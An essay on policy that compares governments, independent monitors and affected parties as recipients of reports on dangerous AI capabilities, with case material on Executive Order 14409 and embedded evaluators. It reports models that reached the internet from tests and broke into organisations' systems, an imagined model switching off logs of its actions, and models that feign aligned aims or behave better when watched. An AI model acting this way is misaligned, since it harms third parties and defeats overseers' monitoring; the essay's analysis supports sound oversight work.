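# Who Should Be Told When an AI Developer Discovers a Dangerous Capability: Government, Independent Monitors or Those at Risk

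## What a report of a dangerous capability contains and when it is made

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test each new model before releasing it. Sometimes the tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended software or helping someone make a biological weapon. Weeks or months may pass between that discovery and the model's public release. During that time, the developer can keep the finding to itself or give someone outside the company a capability report, which describes what the model can do and presents the evidence. There is no settled view on who should receive it. The main candidates are a government, an independent monitor (a body outside both the developer and the government that examines models or company records), and the affected parties, meaning the people and organisations that would bear the harm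 or have to repair the exposed systems.

### Dangerous capabilities and how developers find them

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or left the model unsupervised. The term has been hard to define more precisely. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an American reporting system, takes its definition from a 2023 executive order. That definition covered models that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, that find and exploit software flaws automatically across many targets, or that escape human control through deception. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the paper independently complained that such definitions are too vague. A vague definition can lead a company that fears liability for not reporting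 to report everything and overwhelm the recipient. It can also lead a company to report nothing if it is unsure whether legal protections cover its finding. The US government now also has a narrower category, the "covered frontier model" of Executive Order 14409, for models whose cyber capabilities it judges to exceed a classified threshold.

Developers test for dangerous capabilities in several ways. Automated evaluations give the model tasks that a computer can score. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet, and the testers compare the results. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards that make a released model refuse dangerous requests, to find out the most the model could do.

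Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, ran all of these tests on Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the cyber tests clearly showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance.

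The biological result was harder to interpret. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons background, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders then counted critical failures, errors that would each ruin the procedure, out of a possible 18. The twelve participants who worked with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for the ten who worked with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and neither average met Anthropic's bar for a notable result, which was fewer than 1.8 critical failures. So the model helped, but the groups were small, and someone with a perfect protocol would still have to carry it out successfully. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for significant help with known weapons.

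A working break-in is close to proof of the capability. The biological finding is a judgement about what a small trial implies, so a recipient who isn't also given the trial results has little basis for assessing it.

### A capability, a flaw or an incident

Testing can also reveal flaws and incidents, which call for different recipients than a capability does. A capability is something the model can do, such as find unknown flaws in browsers. A flaw is a defect in someone else's product, such as a browser that mishandles a particular input. An incident is harm or a breach that has already happened.

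In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest incident dated from April. Two of the organisations told Anthropic that they had not previously detected the activity, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

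The victim is the obvious first party to tell about an incident, since it has to find out what the intruder touched and may not know that anything happened. For a flaw, the obvious recipient is whoever maintains the software and can write the fix. A capability has no such obvious recipient. Many organisations run software that a strong enough model could break into, and most of them can do little just from knowing that such a model exists. The parties able to reduce the harm, known in this literature as defenders, also vary with the danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the US health department as a key defender against biological weapons, and the developer itself where the worry is a model escaping control. Most of the disagreement about who should be told is therefore about capabilities.

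### From training to release

The period before release can last months, as it did with Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very strong, and Anthropic was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review before wide internal use to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Further testing revealed the model's cyber capability, and on 7 April Anthropic announced it and gave access only to a small group of partners that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. It had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

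That makes six weeks of internal use before the announcement, then nine weeks of limited access. Other models have had longer or shorter waits. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's internal use of GPT-4 at roughly six months. For GPT-5, the paper could establish only that outside testers had access to it for three weeks before release.

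If the duty to report began with general release, a report on this class of model could have come fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. The danger begins before release. Employees may have versions without safeguards, and the model itself may have access to the company's code and security systems. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could run it without restrictions. Delaney and colleagues group these risks into two kinds, harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative and misuse by insiders.

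A reporting requirement tied to release would not cover models that are never released. One of the models involved in the July break-ins was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues for this reason that safeguards have to cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed making firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

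Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer report when it deploys, inside the company, a system riskier than anything it has released. The added risk might come from greater capability, missing safeguards, or a training method that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. If the new system undermines the developer's previous argument that internal use is safe, the developer would submit an updated argument within 14 days. Otherwise it would report every three months, the interval that the California and New York laws suggest.

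If the 14 days had run from 24 February, Anthropic's report would have been due on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. A quarterly report alone might have missed the whole period of internal use, depending on when it was due. With an early deadline, however, the developer may not yet know what the model can do, and a report on 10 March might have contained much less about browsers and operating systems than one written in April. A short early report followed by a fuller one after a significant test result seems sensible, though someone would have to decide which results are significant. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) left open whether the trigger should be a fixed number of days around release or a capability threshold, and noted that a threshold may be harder to define.

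Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups for testing, including government organisations, and used their results in its own assessment. But a developer can choose not to invite outside testers, so the proposals concentrate on a duty to report by a set date.

### What a full report holds

The published proposals largely agree on what a report should contain. O'Brien and colleagues want a full account of the tests and their results, existing and planned safeguards, the plan for responding to an incident, and the computing power used in training. Delaney and colleagues add the developer's best arguments against its own conclusion and an explanation of any evidence it left out. They also want a technical annex detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, though much of the information in these reports would also be useful to an attacker.

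| Part of the report | What the recipient learns | What an attacker could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Which tasks the model completed, and how it compared with people and earlier models | Proof that the capability exists, and sometimes a list of unrepaired flaws |
| Method | The prompts, tools and scoring rules | Instructions for drawing the capability out of a similar model |
| Confidence | Sample sizes, counterarguments, tests not run | Very little |
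| Safeguards | Filters, access limits, security around the weights | Gaps to probe |
| Release plans | Who will have access, and from when | Whom to impersonate or rob, and when |

The test method is the awkward part of the report to share. A recipient needs the prompts and tools to repeat a test, but anyone who steals them can repeat it too. For a cyber capability, the most convincing evidence is a set of working attacks on software that people still use, so a developer should not send it to a long list of recipients.

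The proposals differ on whether a report should describe how the developer built the model. Kolt and colleagues would have developers describe architecture, data and training techniques to governments, but not to rival companies or outside experts. O'Brien and colleagues would leave these details out, since they are trade secrets and thieves could use them to build a competing system. The narrower list looks right for a capability report, because a defender can repair a browser without knowing how the developer trained the model that broke it. Kolt and colleagues had the wider purpose of informing future regulation.

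### The model from cybersecurity, and its limits

Computer security has long had a routine for handling dangerous evidence, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker or to a coordinator. Because one flaw may affect many products, the coordinator finds out who else has the same problem and helps the makers agree on a fix. Meanwhile, the finder holds off publishing for a limited period, called an embargo. Once the makers have issued the fix, the coordinator publishes an advisory so that users know to install it.

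CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures in this way since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say the embargo traditionally lasted a few months, during which the finder could still warn affected parties privately. A maker cannot keep the report secret by ignoring it, because the finder is free to publish when the embargo ends.

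Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same routine for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. They propose a clearinghouse that would take in reports from many finders, grade them and notify every affected developer at once. This suits jailbreaks because they work against identifiable companies' products, and those companies can usually block them. O'Brien and colleagues extended the idea to capabilities. In their design, a finder reports to a coordinator, which passes the serious cases to defenders. They describe this design as based only "loosely" on the cybersecurity practice.

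Dangerous capabilities are harder to disclose than software flaws. A software flaw can be reported to the product's maker, but no single body is responsible for receiving reports of a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear ownership even within government for newer risks such as deception by models. Often there is no patch either. The developer can add filters or withhold the model, but the capability is still there, and other developers will reach it as training gets cheaper. Without a fix to wait for, it is hard to say when an embargo should end. Publication also does harm by alerting attackers to what has become possible.

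Another difference, less discussed in the proposals, is who makes the discovery. In cybersecurity the finder is often an outsider, and the threat of publication works because the maker cannot silence them. When a dangerous capability is discovered before release, the finder is usually the developer, which hopes to sell the model. If the developer says nothing, there may be nobody else who can publish the finding.

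The analogy fits cyber capabilities better than biological ones. A model that can find flaws can list them, and each can then be reported to the maker of the affected product through ordinary disclosure. O'Brien and colleagues sketch a scenario in which US agencies and a developer use the model to repair critical infrastructure, so that a rival state's equivalent model does little damage a year later. In biology there is no such list of flaws to fix, and the defences are better screening of DNA orders, new vaccines and closer monitoring, most of which take far longer than a few months.

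### Five tests of a recipient

Kolt and colleagues argue that a government receiving such reports should have information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They also warn that developers may misreport, by accident or on purpose, and that recipients may misuse what they learn. Together, these points give five tests for any recipient.

1. Can it understand the report? Someone has to know whether an average of 4.3 critical failures out of 18 is alarming.
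2. Can it check the report? That generally takes access to the model, preferably the version without safeguards, and staff who can rerun the tests.
3. Can it keep the report secret? Each additional reader is another target for theft.
4. Can it act? Depending on the danger, this could mean repairing software, tightening the screening of DNA orders, or having the authority to delay a release.
5. Will it refrain from abusing the report? A recipient might use the capability for its own attacks, pass commercial secrets to a rival, or turn the information against the company that supplied it.

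A military cyber agency could probably understand a report about hacking, check it, keep it secure and act on it, but few organisations would have more use for the capability. A hospital group would have no wish to use it to attack anyone, though it would struggle to tell a strong report from a weak one.

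## The case for telling the government first

The main reason to tell a government first is that it can act on the report. A dangerous capability may require someone to delay a release, protect the model's weights from a foreign intelligence service, or get a software fix into thousands of hospitals and power companies. Only a government has the authority and reach to do all of these. An independent monitor can recommend them, and a hospital can install the fix on its own systems.

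### What only a government can do

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) set out this view in full in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, before the current models existed. They borrowed from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their nature or timing. They imagined three emergencies: a model escapes its developer's control, a foreign state steals a model's weights, and a public model helps users make biological weapons. For each, they asked how the US government would find out and what it could do next.

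In the first scenario, the developer's tests suggest that a model may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure computers. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because they expect a less careful rival to build the same thing. Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours. A body without legal powers could only ask the company to pause, as the safety team already had.

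The story is invented, but developers do reason this way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't commit on its own to the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. A government can bind every developer within its borders at once. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, notes that the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

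In the second scenario, a developer knows how strong its model is, while intelligence agencies have picked up signs that a foreign state plans to steal it. Each fact makes the other more alarming, and only the government can put them together. It could then order a lockdown of the data centre, confront the suspected state through diplomats, or disrupt the attackers' systems. For nuclear weapons, a developer may be unable to assess the danger without official help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

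A government can also organise defence across industries while showing the report to few people. One agency can keep the evidence and send thousands of organisations only what they need to protect themselves. A rural hospital, for example, needs the patch and a reason to install it quickly, but not the working attack that proved the patch necessary.

Finally, somebody has to decide how much danger to accept. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy decide together. The public, which would bear much of the harm, chose none of these people, but it can vote out a government that judges badly. This is probably the weakest of the four arguments while reports stay secret, since voters can't punish a mistake they never hear about. The argument depends on legislators or courts being able to see what officials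 saw.

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the government needs to know early. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the top openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a catastrophically dangerous model has been created, its owner can't prove that every copy is gone. Once the weights are public, a government has almost no way to stop people using them. Barnett warns that a company could train and release such a model before officials knew it existed, and he wants mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips.

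This argument may support more than capability reports. If the point of no return comes when training ends, a report written after testing is too late, and Barnett wants governments to be able to step in before anyone trains such a model. Reports on earlier models would still show officials how close developers were getting, particularly to systems that can automate AI research. Where the main danger is that the wrong people will use a model, as with Mythos Preview's hacking ability, there is still time to act in the months before release.

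### What developers have promised to tell governments

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The policies of the three best-known American developers contain little about notifying a government, and Anthropic has dropped the clearest promise to do so.

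The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to notifying "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its default standard. For models it did not release publicly, Anthropic said in a footnote that it expected it would "likely" share the details of its evaluations with the government instead of publishing a summary.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no such clause. It makes a narrower promise that if a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic will prepare recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats and share them with policymakers. The company could keep that promise without handing over its test results. Anthropic seems to have removed the notification clause when it completely rewrote the policy on 24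 February 2026, since it lists no such change for any later version. Its staff began using Mythos Preview that same day, so the rewritten policy was in force while the company decided whom to tell about the model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) introduced public Risk Reports, which the company publishes in redacted form every three to six months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed these reports but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also noted that the new version removed the policy's references to cyber operations. Anthropic's main safety policy therefore has no threshold for hacking, the capability that led the company to restrict Mythos Preview.

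The transparency commitments in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, cover publishing results and working with outside testers. For nuclear and radiological dangers, OpenAI would strengthen safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Its section on external reporting covers incidents, which OpenAI will report where the law requires it or where contacting someone is otherwise "advisable". A company that had discovered a dangerous capability but had no incident would have nothing to report under that section.

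OpenAI went beyond these commitments with its Astra model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI wrote that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test the model, which suggests that at least some of the government's testing was still to come when the public found out. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

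Google DeepMind (2025) made a more conditional promise in February 2025. It would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and if sharing would help the development of safe AI. Because the risk must be "unmitigated", a company that believes its filters have dealt with the danger has no reason under this wording to tell anyone, even though filters are no defence against theft of the weights. Google DeepMind has revised its policy twice since then, most recently in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that version, found that the policy still relied on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

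Loose wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. These scores measure what companies wrote down, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both involved government testers without a firm written promise to do so. But without such a promise, a company can stop involving them, and outsiders might not notice.

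### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary channel between developers and the federal government for models with strong hacking abilities. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, giving agencies 60 days to design a detailed framework. They have not published the framework, so the order is the best public guide to how the channel works.

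The first part is a classified benchmark, a set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. Giving this decision to an intelligence agency is controversial. Secrecy stops developers from tuning a model to score just below the threshold, but it also leaves them unable to work out whether their model is covered. The agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate", but otherwise the developer has to ask.

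The second part is the voluntary framework, under which a developer "would be able to" do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will receive the model early.

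The 30 days come before the model is released to the partners, who get it before the public. For Mythos Preview, they would have come before Project Glasswing began on 7 April, not before the general release of Fable 5 in June.

A separate section on software flaws directs the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that organisations don't interfere with each other, confirms that the flaws are real, decides which to fix first and helps distribute the patches. Its job is narrower than that of the coordinator O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024, which would also have received reports about capabilities. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities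 get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise agencies to require a licence, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model. The order therefore does not stop a developer from showing the government a model, hearing serious concerns and releasing it anyway, though other legal powers remain in place.

The order provides for access to a model if the developer offers it, but it does not require the developer to report its own findings.

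### One imagined model in the channel

Suppose a developer finishes testing a new model on 1 March. The model can break into software that most hospitals use. In a small trial, it also helped biologists plan work with a dangerous virus, and in a few test runs it switched off the logs of its actions. The developer decides to cooperate fully through the channel the order describes.

| Date | What the developer does | What the government learns |
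|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Finishes its tests | Nothing |
| 5 March | Asks whether the model is covered | That the model exists, plus any evidence the developer chooses to offer |
| 15 March | Receives the NSA Director's decision that it is | How the model's hacking compares with the classified threshold |
| 15 March to 14 April | Gives federal testers access | Whatever the testers can get the model to do in 30 days |
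| Early April | Agrees a list of trusted partners | Who will have the model first, and when |
| From 14 April | Gives the partners access, and they send the flaws they find to the clearinghouse | Which software needs repair |
| June | Releases the model to everyone | Nothing that the public doesn't also learn |

By mid-April, the government knows a good deal about the hacking from its own tests. Such tests have an advantage over a written report because the testers don't have to trust the developer's figures and may find things the developer missed.

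The government's testers may also miss things the developer found. The company's staff have spent months with the model and know which prompts and tools bring out its abilities, while the testers have at most 30 days. The order doesn't require the developer to share its methods or results, or specify whether the testers get the version without safeguards. The process doesn't cover the biology trial or the missing logs, though an official might come across either problem by luck, or a conscientious developer might mention it.

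The time limit may also be too short for the way companies now work. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on 6 August. If federal access had begun that day and lasted the full 30 days, it would have ended on 5 September, two days after OpenAI released the model to the public.

All of this assumes that the developer cooperates. If it skips the question on 5 March, the government's column can stay empty until June without the developer breaking any rule in the order.

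### The reporting duty of 2023

The federal government required reports for a time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", the powerful general models whose definition O'Brien and colleagues borrowed. According to Wasil and colleagues, these developers had to notify the government of plans to build such a model and report how they protected its development, who held its weights, and what any red-team tests found. Companies with large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

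Under the old duty, by contrast, the developer would have had to give the government its red-team results on all three of the imagined model's dangers, because the duty's definition covered them all. But the duty had a serious gap, because it did not require companies to run any safety tests, and a company that hadn't looked for a dangerous capability had no results to share. It also gave officials the developer's account of the model, whereas the 2026 order gives them the model itself and makes the account optional.

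A government that wanted to be sure of hearing first would need both. The two are compatible because the 2026 order withholds authority for licences, permits and advance clearance, and a duty to report is none of these. Congress could require developers to hand over their findings and still let them decide whether to release.

### Unwilling companies, other dangers and a shortage of experts

The Congressional Research Service warns that the order's voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. The administration responds in the order's opening section that it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service also notes that companies that take part may gain closer cooperation with the security agencies. This may be enough for a company that wants government contracts and goodwill, but it is less likely to persuade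 one that fears a delay or an embarrassing finding. Officials may most need a report from the latter kind of company.

Wasil and Barnett would answer by requiring companies to report and by finding ways to hear from people inside them. Wasil and colleagues suggest monthly interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. These measures would help when a company stays silent, but only if its employees are willing to talk. In a 2024 statement that the paper quotes, former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. A legal duty to report would also help with this, because it would make concealing a finding illegal.

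The restriction to cyber capabilities is harder to justify as a permanent arrangement. It makes some sense as a starting point, since hacking is the easier danger to measure and defend against. Earlier agreements also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but they left out other frontier developers. The 2026 order also fits badly with Anthropic's own policy. The order covers hacking, for which Anthropic has no threshold, and omits new biological weapons, the one area where Anthropic promises to share something with policymakers. This fault in the order doesn't count against telling a government in general. The system that Wasil and colleagues propose would cover all three of the emergencies they planned for, including the biological one.

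Staffing is a problem for any version of the idea. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order leaves it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources. The order directs the government's personnel office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists, but it relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year. Wasil and colleagues would add a permanent emergency unit, written plans for particular dangers and regular drills, so that officials don't have to learn the subject during a crisis.

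Even with more staff, the government would still have to work out what a result means. Barnett, who wants governments to have far more information than they get now, concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that it is hard to turn a score into a level of risk. The NSA can probably find people who can judge how serious a hacking result is. But a biological trial like the one on Mythos Preview needs biologists to interpret it, and the order makes no specific provision for them.

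## The case for telling independent monitors

An independent monitor can hire specialists that a government agency lacks. It has no power to fine a company or stop a release, so a developer risks less by being candid with it. Unlike a government, it has no use for a hacking tool. It can also say publicly that a developer's account is wrong, which an official could not do if the evidence were classified.

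### Access instead of a report

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a developer's reasons for telling independent monitors. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. So it shows the evidence to outside evaluators, who share their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Anthropic wants these evaluators to know how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to have the aims its trainers want. They also shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially.

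*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that this access has to start early. The paper notes that until recently outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. By then, a model working against its developer could already have tampered with its successor. Much of the danger also depends on things that testing the model can't show, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy in use. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research concludes that tests of finished models couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

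Apollo Research would itself receive the access it is asking for, but Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use support its point about timing. An embedded assessor, a monitor whose staff work inside the company, also doesn't depend on the developer to write a capability report. The developer of the imagined model would find it harder to hide a result from on-site staff who can read the test records than from an agency it never contacted.

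Small independent teams have found vulnerabilities in AI developers' systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the testing.

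The case for monitors is weaker on secrecy. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A monitor that held working attacks from several developers would be a far more attractive target, and a nonprofit can't match an intelligence agency's defences. Embedding monitors with the developer reduces this risk because the evidence can stay on the developer's premises and machines.

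### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

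Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. METR publishes the results and Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

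OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject. The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Monitor | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Anthropic's assessments of risk | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
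| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Intermediate versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | OpenAI's general terms |
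| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Problems that arise during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

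The restriction on Transluce matters most before a model is released. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI has tested but not released, including the model's unedited reasoning, but can't publish results about it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. The published terms mention no route to a government agency. Under these terms, Transluce could tell OpenAI's executives and the committee about an alarming discovery in an unreleased model, but not the public.

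The rules on talking to staff are also tight. Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal publicly. When an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wasn't on the list and believed that managers were burying a test result therefore couldn't discuss it with the assessors without OpenAI knowing, which would probably deter most people.

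Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily, but judged that they fell short of what Altman had promised.

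The right to describe these limits is one of the more valuable terms. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls a similar right essential to the pilot. With this information, readers can at least discount a reassuring verdict if the assessor couldn't see the relevant evidence.

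OpenAI's first assessments cover safeguards and alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. None is meant to measure how well a model can hack or help make a weapon. Of the imagined model's three dangers, these assessors would be looking only for the missing logs. They might notice the other two, but the published terms would not require OpenAI to show them the results.

### What METR found at Anthropic

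METR disagreed with Anthropic even before METR's staff had employee-like access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

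On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's agreement is worrying because its main reason for thinking the risk was low will stop applying as the models improve.

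In its most detailed investigation, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. Such acceleration would be a dangerous capability if it let a company build much stronger models faster than anyone could test them, and it falls outside the channel that Executive Order 14409 set up for hacking capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

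METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

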